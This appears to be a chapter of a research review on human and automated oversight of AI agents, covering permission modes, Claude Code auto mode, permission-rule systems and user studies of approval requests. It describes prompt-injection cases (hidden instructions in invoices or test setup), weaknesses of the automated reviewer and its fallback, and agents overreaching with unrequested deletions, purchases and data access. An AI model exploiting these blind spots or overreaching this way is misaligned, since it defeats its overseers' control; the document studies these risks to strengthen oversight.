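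A plan lets the manager correct a misunderstanding before work starts. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) drafted plans with their agents, partly because the agents otherwise often filled gaps in the instructions wrongly. But someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one action, since a step such as "Pay the printer" doesn't show which account the money will go to.

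Approving a plan can also change the permission mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a Claude Code user can approve a plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning. Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but pressing it while these options are open approves the plan.

### Five authority modes for robots

Robots make the timing of human control easier to see, because their actions take time and can hurt someone. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose five authority modes for embodied agents, which act in the physical world:

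- **Approval-required:** a person confirms the action before it starts.
- **Approval-on-escalation:** a person confirms only in high-risk situations.
- **Interrupt-enabled:** a person can pause or stop the action at any time.
- **Takeover-enabled:** a person can assume direct control.
- **Review-only:** a person inspects the action afterwards.

The same action can need approval in one setting but not in another. Qin and colleagues handle this with "environment profiles". A simulated robot needs no approval, while a robot that shares a room with people needs approval for certain actions and must keep out of some areas. The software can also make a requested action safer without human approval, for example by reducing grip force and speed. In one scenario, a person walks into the robot's zone while it is fetching an object. The system pauses, hands over to human supervision and resumes when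 the zone is clear.

An office could likewise let the agent make payments freely from a test account and require approval for the real one. The power to interrupt the agent applies less well to office work. It helps with a long job such as sorting a year of mail, but a bank transfer may finish before the manager has read the notification, so the manager needs to check payments beforehand. Qin and colleagues tested their framework in simulation with simulated approvals, so their results don't show how well people would judge the requests.

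Software agents use similar arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common ones: approval before an action, review after it, and a halt when there is a risk signal, such as sensitive data or low confidence.

### Confirmation as a scheduling problem

An early mistake can spoil the rest of a task even when no single step is dangerous. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem whose goal is to finish the task correctly in the least time.

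In an initial study, eight people were observed using existing agents. When the final result looked wrong, they usually went back to the beginning, searched for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

The model turns this routine into an expected time. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step *i* is right, and the next check comes after step *j*. If every step takes the same time to inspect and to redo, the expected time to finish is

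*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *B*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *B*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum covers each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and

- *c* is the time the check takes;
- *P* is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right;
- *B*(*x*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *x*;
- *F*(*m*) is the chance that the first error occurs at step *m*;
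- *d* is the time to inspect one step, *f* the time to explain the fix, and *r* the time to redo one step.

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, then *P* = *p*^(*j*−*i*) and *F*(*m*) = *p*^(*m*−*i*−1) × (1 − *p*). The program starts from the last step, which always gets a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every position.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of 10, and each step takes 20 seconds to redo. With one check at the end, it must redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. With a check after step 5, it must redo only four, which takes 80 seconds. If the mistake is in step 9 instead, the check after step 5 makes it quicker to find but doesn't reduce the number of steps to redo.

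In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checks cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

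Participants were not good at guessing where they needed checks. Many thought shopping was trivial and expected few interruptions, although the agent often failed at it.

This model counts only time, so it suits work that an agent can redo. Redoing a transfer does not bring money back from a stranger's account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent seems. Their simulated agents got 7% to 12.5% of steps wrong. Under the model, a more accurate agent would generally need fewer checks, but a wrong payment would cost the firm just as much.

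### What 1,053 testers approved

For routine actions, the alternative to human approval is often approval by a model. Anthropic compared the two before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

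The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. Subtraction gives the rest:

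| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If commands had needed approval from both the model reviewer and a person, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Adding this kind of human review therefore raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the model missed. They would have stopped about 16 if they had caught these as often as they caught dangerous commands in general, which suggests that the commands the model missed were also harder for people to recognise.

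### How far the result carries

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little at stake and may have checked less carefully than someone protecting their own customer database would. Anthropic also does not report how the vendor chose when to make the swap, so the drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between the people or tasks in short and long sessions. The drop is still consistent with research on habituation.

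A high approval rate does not by itself show that people approve requests by reflex, because attentive people would also approve most requests if most were safe. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex. But if only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive person who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

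Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single actions, so they don't approve everything they see. This supports asking fewer and more meaningful questions. It does not show that people spot danger better in plans, because rejecting a plan in Claude Code is also how users ask for changes, and a first plan may need changes more often than a single command does.

The study did not vary the design of the request either. People might have done better with a request that explained the damage in plain words or looked different from the fifty before it. The 13.6% is therefore a result for one interface, not a limit on how well people can review requests.

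A catch rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is good, since one that blocked everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, or about nine. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewing model.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with real auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions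 and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. If many users do the same, the manual sessions contain riskier work, which explains some of the gap. The comparison also excludes sessions that the safety systems never flagged.

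### How auto mode hands a decision back

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its working folder with few checks. Standing rules determine whether some other actions are allowed, and the reviewing model assesses most of the rest.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from arguing for approval and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. But it also gives the reviewer less context. If the user never named a specific job, the reviewer cannot check whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

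In the design Anthropic described in March, a fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The second pass raised the share of missed overreach from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted because it also cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, leading to far fewer interruptions.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. The operator can find the blocked action in a list and approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Anthropic's software goes back to asking the operator for approval. Users cannot change these thresholds. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the action does not run.

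This fallback has two weaknesses. It counts only blocked actions, so an action that the reviewer wrongly allows never brings in a person. Approving the disputed action also turns auto mode back on, so one hurried "Yes" both runs the action and ends the manual review. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask, in which case the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

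Auto mode has still spread quickly. Anthropic's launch announcement in March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. Five months later it was the default for many Claude Code users. A change announced in October makes it the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, including for people who never write code. Administrators on Enterprise plans will get an email before their default changes. They can also choose whether staff can permanently approve connected tools that can change data, using a separate setting that is off by default and is described in Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

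Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that a business runs on. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* gives similar advice for office work, telling users to stay close, or switch to manual approval, when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. It also lists actions that the browser agent may not take in any mode, including purchases and permanent deletions.

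### The case against automated review

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. But he objects that a reviewer with an 89% catch rate still lets 11% of dangerous actions through, and these add up. If an agent attempted ten such actions, each with an independent 89% chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. At the testers' catch rate, at least one success would be almost certain, but 69% is still far too high when a company's bank account is at risk.

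Willison also wants more independent confirmation, especially on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with approvals bypassed and no additional safeguards, so the result reflects the models' own resistance much more than the reviewer's effect. The safety company Apollo Research separately attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples. The reviewer missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

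Willison worries about an attack in which the instructions for running a software test tell the agent to fetch some files with a program that secretly steals data. The command looks like an ordinary part of the job. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which protects the firm even when the reviewer and the operator are both fooled.

Another objection is that the reviewer can misjudge consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. In the office, a reviewer that had not been told about the dispute with the printer could take "deal with the printer's invoice" as permission to pay.

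The tester experiment could not measure what a person's own knowledge adds, because its commands were clearly dangerous from the text alone. Anthropic itself says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The evidence supports replacing reflexive human approvals with a model's review, but not removing people from decisions that depend on what they know.

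### A routing table for the office

The manager can sort actions by whether the firm can undo them, whether the decision depends on something only the manager knows, and how often the decision will come up. A frequent request with a predictable answer should fall under a narrow rule or go to the reviewer. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied were more cautious about sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions, and a person should approve actions of these kinds even when they seem routine.

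The amounts below are examples, and each firm would set its own. Any action that fits no row goes to the manager, and an unanswered approval request counts as a refusal.

| Action | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, sort mail, compare flights | Standing rule allows it; the manager checks a sample each week | Frequent, and mistakes are easy to correct |
| Write a reply | Standing rule allows a draft | Nothing leaves the office yet |
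| Send a routine reply to a known contact | Automated reviewer | Frequent and usually harmless; complaints and disputes go to the manager |
| Book a hotel with free cancellation | Automated reviewer; the manager sees the booking before the deadline | The firm can undo it until then |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Manager | The traveller's plans may have changed |
| Pay a known supplier less than €200 | Standing rule, up to €500 a day in total; above that, manager | The daily limit catches a series of small payments |
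| Pay the printer's €1,840 invoice | Manager, after the reviewer has screened it | The manager knows whether the firm accepts the bill |
| Add a supplier or change its account number | Manager, after calling a number already on file | One false entry can redirect every later payment |
| Process all the month's invoices | Manager approves the plan; each payment still follows its own row | A plan does not show every account number |
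| Send the client list outside the firm | Manager | Nobody can take the data back |
| Delete mail | Standing rule allows moving it to the bin and forbids emptying the bin | The firm can restore what the agent deletes by mistake |
| Change the agent's own permissions | Manager, with the contractor's explanation | One change can affect every other row |
| Pay more than €10,000 | Nobody through the agent; the manager uses the bank directly | Rare enough to do by hand |

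## Letting non-experts write standing rules

Several rows of the office's routing table depend on standing rules, such as the one that lets the agent pay small amounts to known suppliers. The contractor could write all of these rules, but the manager knows what the firm wants better than the contractor does.

Michael and Roesner divide the process of turning a person's wish into a working rule into three steps. Specification is how the user expresses the rule. Derivation turns that expression into the rule the software stores. Enforcement compares the agent's actions with the stored rule while the agent works.

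A manager might write the rule "never pay anyone new". Specification is easy because the manager only types the sentence. Derivation requires deciding what "new" means. A company missing from the supplier list is clearly new, but a supplier of ten years that has just changed its bank account may need the same caution. Enforcement requires a program that checks the payee and account number before the payment is sent. An error at any step can defeat the rule, and the manager usually sees only the first step.

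### Twenty-one proposals

Michael and Roesner sorted 21 proposed permission systems by how they handle each step. The table gives one system for each main type and shows how that type might work in the office. Many systems combine several types.

| Step | Type | Example | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | No rule from the user | DRIFT | The manager only sets the task |
| | Plain language | IronCurtain | The manager types "never pay anyone new" |
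| | Fixed choices | IsolateGPT | The manager picks "always", "once" or "never" |
| | Security labels | PRUDENTIA | The manager marks a request as private or public |
| | Structured rules | Progent | The manager fills in a tool, a condition and a response |
| | Program code | AgentSpec | The contractor writes a small program |
| Derivation | A model predicts the rule | DRIFT | The software guesses the limits from the task |
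| | A model translates the rule | IronCurtain | The typed sentence becomes a formal rule |
| | A fixed procedure translates it | MiniScope | A solver finds the fewest permissions that will do |
| | No translation | Progent | The software applies the rule as written |
| Enforcement | A model judges each action | AirGapAgent | A second model decides whether the payee is new |
| | A model writes checking code for each task | ShieldAgent | Each batch of invoices gets its own check |
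| | Ordinary code checks each action | Progent | A program looks the payee up in a list |
| | A person judges | PRUDENTIA | The manager decides whether to override a default |

The survey focuses on three qualities. Twelve systems require little effort from the user, eleven give rules a precise formal meaning, and twelve enforce them deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same answer. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system has all three.

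Their own lists cast some doubt on this, because one system, FORGE, appears under all three headings. It accepts policies in plain language, stores them in a formal one, and uses a model during enforcement only where the user's policy requires it. Still, the general difficulty is real, because plain language is easy to write but usually needs a model to interpret it, while a precise rule requires the user to spell out the meaning.

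Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a rule later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two systems learn rules from the user's answers but give the user no way to prevent or undo this learning.

### From a sentence to a permission

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a system that makes all three steps visible. Suppose a user wants the agent to see July's appointments:

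1. The user writes "Grant access to calendar for July 2026 to see my schedule".
2. A model translates this into a resource and an action, here the calendar for July 2026 and "read".
3. The user reviews the result, changes it if necessary, and adds it to the active permissions.
4. When the agent calls the calendar, code supplied by the calendar application works out which permissions the call needs.
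5. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent has from those it needs. If nothing remains, the call runs. Otherwise AC4A refuses it and shows the user what is missing.

If the agent asks for appointments from 20 July to 10 August, the call fails because the agent has permission for July but not August. The agent also can't delete a July appointment, because deletion needs "write" permission.

Step 4 relies on the application to describe its own calls correctly. If a calendar application labels a call as reading only January when it also reads half of February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. On web pages, the agent can see any element that nobody has linked to a permission.

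Step 3 relies on the user to notice a bad translation. AC4A helps by displaying active permissions as ordinary sentences, but it also has a "YOLO" mode in which a model writes and activates missing permissions by itself. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log. They demonstrate AC4A with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. These examples show that the mechanism works, but not how carefully an office manager would review a translation.

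Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested plain-language rules with people. In their system, ConLeash, a model proposes a formal version of the user's rule and then, in a separate request, writes test cases for it. An ordinary program runs the rule on the tests, and the model tries again if the rule gives a wrong answer. Sixteen participants wrote three rules each, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). ConLeash translated and enforced 45 of the 48 correctly. The other three were too vague, for example "don't touch my photos", which could forbid opening, moving or deleting them.

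On a benchmark of partly synthetic sessions, ConLeash caught 341 of 356 steps that broke a user's rule. It missed some of the others because its formal language lacked concepts that the rules used. For example, it could not enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it could not distinguish a colleague's address from an outsider's. An interface should report such a gap when the user writes the rule. If the language can't express "new supplier", the manager needs to know before relying on the rule.

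### Rules predicted from past choices

Software could also infer people's rules from their earlier decisions, so that they don't have to write them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 205 people in the United States who imagined they were training a future assistant. In 20 scenarios, they decided which personal data it could share with tools such as a bank or a travel service. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for now and have the assistant ask again next time. In five scenarios, the assistant also requested data it did not need.

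The researchers then built a predictor that combines a person's past answers with those of people who answered similarly. It matched 85.1% of the decisions held out for testing. Restricting it to high-confidence predictions raised the match rate to 94.4% but covered only about a quarter of the cases, leaving the rest to the person.

Of the 7,563 permanent answers in the test data, 5,244 allowed sharing, so a program that always predicted "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time. The predictor improves on this baseline by about 16 percentage points. It scored 66.9% without any record of the person's past decisions, slightly worse than always sharing, and 77.7% with a history of one to four scenarios.

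The predictor did badly on some of the data that matters most in an office. Its accuracy on payment details was 59.1%, mostly because it withheld details that people were willing to share. That mistake causes delay, but the predictor also made the opposite one, sharing 15.2% of the items that people wanted withheld.

Even an accurate predictor would copy people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed the assistant needed the data it asked for, they shared it 78% of the time, and a prediction that matches such an answer still counts as correct in the accuracy score. The predictor also learned only from "always" and "never" answers. In more than half of all answers, participants instead asked the assistant to check again next time, so they had not yet chosen a rule. It is therefore safer to present a prediction as a suggestion that the person can read and reject.

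### Four rules for a simulated day

In Yan's comparison of the three ways to decide an action, participants' own rules blocked the least overreach. The 113 participants, recruited online in August 2026, did not work in the software industry. In a session of about 11 minutes, they supervised an assistant through one scripted day of email, a trip to the airport, and some tidying up afterwards.

The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of its task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport and sending a reply to a dinner host. The other seven were overreach:

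- calling the airport to confirm the flight;
- adding $12 travel insurance;
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet;
- reading recent bank transactions;
- posting publicly that the user was travelling;
- buying a $25 lounge pass;
- reading private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. The second group had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and sent ten to the participant. Yan had generated the reviewer's decisions in advance with a language model. The third group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The choices were "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never".

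Consequence categories group actions by what they do to the user instead of by the tool that performs them. An office manager may not know what a tool called "batch_modify" does, but can say whether the agent should delete things. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
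|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| **Overreach blocked** | **59.6%** | **53.9%** | **39.6%** |

All three groups let nearly all the required actions through. After statistical adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewer, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

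The reviewer's 53.9% is weak evidence about the model itself, because the model sent all seven overreach actions to the participant. People made the final decision on every one, as they did in the first group.

### Why people's own rules blocked less

Participants mostly declined to settle anything in advance. They chose "Ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. Their rules dealt with the 245 attempts at overreach, seven for each person, as follows:

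| Rule | Attempts | Blocked | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ask me first | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| **Total** | **245** | **97** | **148** |

People approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. When an "ask" rule prompted them for a decision, they said yes 66.8% of the time, while the group that had to decide on every action said yes to only 40.3% of its overreach actions.

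A simple counterfactual shows how much this matters. If the group with its own rules had kept those rules but approved requests at the other group's rate, it would have blocked

(31 + 199 × (1 − 0.403)) / 245 = (31 + 119) / 245 = 61%

of the overreach, about the same as the group that approved everything. Applying that group's rate for each type of action separately gives almost the same result. So the few rules that settled a question in advance did no harm overall, and the whole shortfall came from the answers people gave when asked.

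Yan cannot say why the people who wrote rules approved so much more. Part of the gap arose because people who chose "Never" for a category did not see its requests, so the remaining answers came from more permissive people. But this cannot explain the final result, because the group let 60.4% of overreach run even when everything "Never" blocked is counted as refused. The smaller number of requests is also an unlikely cause, since the group with the reviewer had even fewer and approved only 46.1% of the overreach. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt protected and read the requests less closely, but the study did not test that.

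Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, and users are entitled to accept something they did not request. All 31 people who were asked about the call to the airport under their own rules approved it, as did 88% of the group asked to approve every action. However, participants had answered questions about similar actions before the task, and they approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

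In the private-data category, 23 of 35 people chose "Ask me first", even though none of the required actions needed private data and "Never" would have blocked nothing useful. If everyone had chosen "Never" for this category and nothing else had changed, the group would have blocked 133 of 245 attempts, or 54%. The participants could not know this when they set the rule. In the other three categories, "Never" would also have blocked useful actions such as the airport ride, so asking was a reasonable choice.

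Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would not have found the weaker protection.

The study covered one simulated day with no real money or messages at stake, and fatigue over months of real requests could change any of the three figures. Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote its own rules. The result was similar without them, though that left only 16 people in the group. The designs also differed in several ways, including when people made decisions and which actions they saw, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. More specific rules might have done better than four broad ones.

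### Connecting categories to tools

A rule against spending money works only if the software can identify which tools spend money. In the experiment, Yan assigned each action to a category by hand. A product would have to categorize every tool an agent connects to, so Yan also built a mapper, which uses a language model to assign each tool to categories based on its name, description and expected inputs. When several rules apply to a tool, the software applies the strictest. If the mapper fails or has low confidence, the software asks the user.

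Three people labelled 120 tools to provide the correct answers. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions and held back the other 100 as a test. The mapper assigned exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69% of the test tools. It got the main action right for 90%, so many of its errors concerned a secondary effect. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, and ordinary ones should be easier.

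Errors matter most when a user has forbidden something. In a simulation that applied a "Never" rule to each category in turn, the mapper failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The mapper was confident in the remaining misses, so this safeguard cannot catch them. Yan also picked ten difficult tools and ran each through the mapper ten times, and five received different action labels from one run to the next.

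The mapper labels a tool by what it can do in general, not by the details of each call. A tool that can both read and delete files therefore gets the same labels for either action. The mapper also relies on the tool's description being accurate, which a dishonest tool maker could exploit. Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

An office can avoid much of this risk because it uses few tools. The contractor can check each tool's categories by hand when connecting it, starting with tools that handle money or send information outside the firm. The interface should show the manager which tools each rule covers, so that the manager has a chance to notice if a payment tool is missing.

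### Making a rule easier to commit to

"Ask me first" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise between the other two choices. Yan suggests telling people this when they choose it, and showing them examples of the requests they will receive and an estimate of how many. Narrower rules could also make it easier to choose one of the other two. A manager who will not let the agent send anything it likes may still let it send receipts to the accountant.

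Li and colleagues found some support for this. Their participants compared ConLeash with an ordinary interface that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" for a whole tool. ConLeash limited each permanent permission, for instance to files in one folder or to a particular recipient. People granted permanent permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the ordinary interface. These limited permissions let 41.9% of the agent's calls run without a new prompt, and ConLeash prompted the user again for any call outside the limits. However, all 16 participants already used agents, nine of them daily, and the comparison did not measure how much overreach they approved. It is still unknown whether narrow rules would close the gap Yan found.

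Spending limits are another way to narrow a rule, but a limit checks only the amount. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers. The agents paid in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller charged again for something they had already bought. In one task with a budget of $0.024, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid twice for the same file and spent $0.013 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the second charge, bought the file from a more expensive seller and spent $0.022. A spending limit would have allowed both, and the agent that made the mistake spent less. The office's €500 daily limit would let the agent pay the same €150 bill three times. The rule also needs to compare each payment with earlier ones and send any bill with a repeated invoice number to the manager.

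A preview would let the manager see a rule's effect before turning it on. It might read: "Last month, this rule would have paid 14 bills without asking you, including 2 from suppliers you had never used." *Faramesh* (2026) describes a way to produce this by deciding each of the agent's recorded requests again under the new rule, without repeating the actions or running the agent. The result covers only what the agent tried that month, so an empty preview doesn't mean that a rule is safe. Adding a few invented cases, such as a bill from an unknown company, would help cover requests the agent didn't make. The preview also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

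The software could propose a rule after several similar answers. If the manager has approved five emails to the same caterer, the interface could offer to allow future emails to that address and keep asking about others. Yan favours such suggestions, provided the user confirms them, but they can be wrong. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* describes Janus, a framework its researchers used to evaluate six designs for permission assistants. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule. Yan reports that tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

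| Design choice | Example for the office | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipients or folders | Send receipts only to the accountant | People used it more readily than broad permissions; effect on overreach unknown |
| Spending limit | €200 a payment, €500 a day | Tests of agents with budgets, not of people setting limits |
| Expiry date | Allow emails to the event venue until 30 June | No user test in the studies by Yan or Li and colleagues |
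| Preview | Show which of last month's payments would have run | A technical method, and a proposal from Yan |
| Suggested rule | Offer a rule after five similar approvals | Tests of prediction accuracy and simulated users |
| Countdown | Move old mail to the bin in 30 seconds unless the manager cancels | A proposal from Yan, for reversible actions only |
| Revocation | Remove a permission from a list | Working prototypes, including AC4A |

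The interface can suggest the expiry date for a rule tied to an event or a project. A rule that forbids something should normally have no expiry date, because the agent would silently gain authority when the rule expired.

Deleting a permission may not revoke the access it gave, because permissions can overlap. In AC4A, a user might allow the agent to read October's calendar and later allow the whole year. Removing the October permission then changes nothing, because the wider one still covers it. Sharma and Grossman leave it to the user to manage such overlaps, which is a lot to expect of someone who set the two permissions months apart. When the manager removes a rule, the interface should check whether the remaining rules still allow the same action and report the result, for example, "The agent can still read October, because you allowed all of 2026 on 9 January."

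## Designing the approval request

Under the office's routing table, the printer's €1,840 invoice goes to the manager. Suppose this request appears on the manager's screen in June:

> The agent wants to use **payments.create** to finish the task you gave it. Allow?
>
> **[Yes]** [Always allow] [No]

A request to approve a payment may not show the manager the payee, the amount or the account number. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found requests with this little detail in real products. Of the 21 agent systems they analysed, 15 ask for approval while the agent works. By default, ChatGPT Actions and Manus showed little more than "Allow this action?" Many others showed the raw command, which a programmer may understand but an office manager usually won't. The most informative displays, such as a view of the exact changes to a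 file, came with less common kinds of approval.

Users may not be able to tell what a command will do even when the approval request shows it in full. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found 31 in which the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

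### What people check before they answer

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of the 115 practitioners in their survey about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Some go straight to the file the request names (31.8%) or to the command or title (25.2%). People probably describe themselves as more careful than they are. A designer should assume that many will read only the first line, and put the action and its most important detail there.

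Respondents look harder at requests that could do damage or that surprise them. About three quarters (76.6%) check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. They also said what makes them grant or refuse one:

| Response | Kind of request | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | Work in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
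| | Clearly limited access | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | An action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

The manager can't copy all these refusals, since an agent that answers mail has to read it. The reasons for the refusals apply more widely, so an approval request should show how far the access extends, what it could damage and which task it is for.

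Salerno and colleagues make five recommendations for permission systems:

1. Make important actions easier to find, instead of simply showing more. In the survey, 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.
2. Separate what the agent may do from what the user wanted. One interviewee opened a whole workspace to an agent so that it could change one project, and it changed others too.
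3. Show whether the user can undo an action, and how. Irreversible actions could carry a stronger warning or need an extra confirmation.
4. Don't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference.
5. Let people refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach, or rule out the approach as well.

These recommendations rest on what people reported about themselves. Salerno and colleagues did not build a request that follows them and test it.

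### Recorded facts and the agent's explanation

The software can take the payee, amount and account number directly from the tool call it will run. The reason for the payment usually comes from the agent, which may be mistaken or may be repeating text that an attacker put in the invoice. The interface should therefore label the explanation as the agent's and keep it separate from the details from the tool call. Of 115 practitioners, 62.6% questioned whether agents were really doing what they claimed.

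Exact details in an approval request may still not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right because the agent made the damaging choice several steps earlier.

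Their system records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files each new file came from. If the agent makes a file from several sources, the tracker assumes that it may contain material from all of them. The approval screen then shows four things:

- the user's original restriction, word for word;
- the exact tool, file and recipient;
- a sentence on the combined effect, here that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor;
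- links to the recorded events that support this sentence, with any missing evidence marked as missing.

The screen doesn't call the action a violation. The user has to compare the effect with the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested this screen against three simpler ones with 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer answered 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time |
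|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool details as well | 52 (43.3%) | 108 | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log as well | 39 (32.5%) | 105 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 29 (24.2%) | 103 | 33.2 s |

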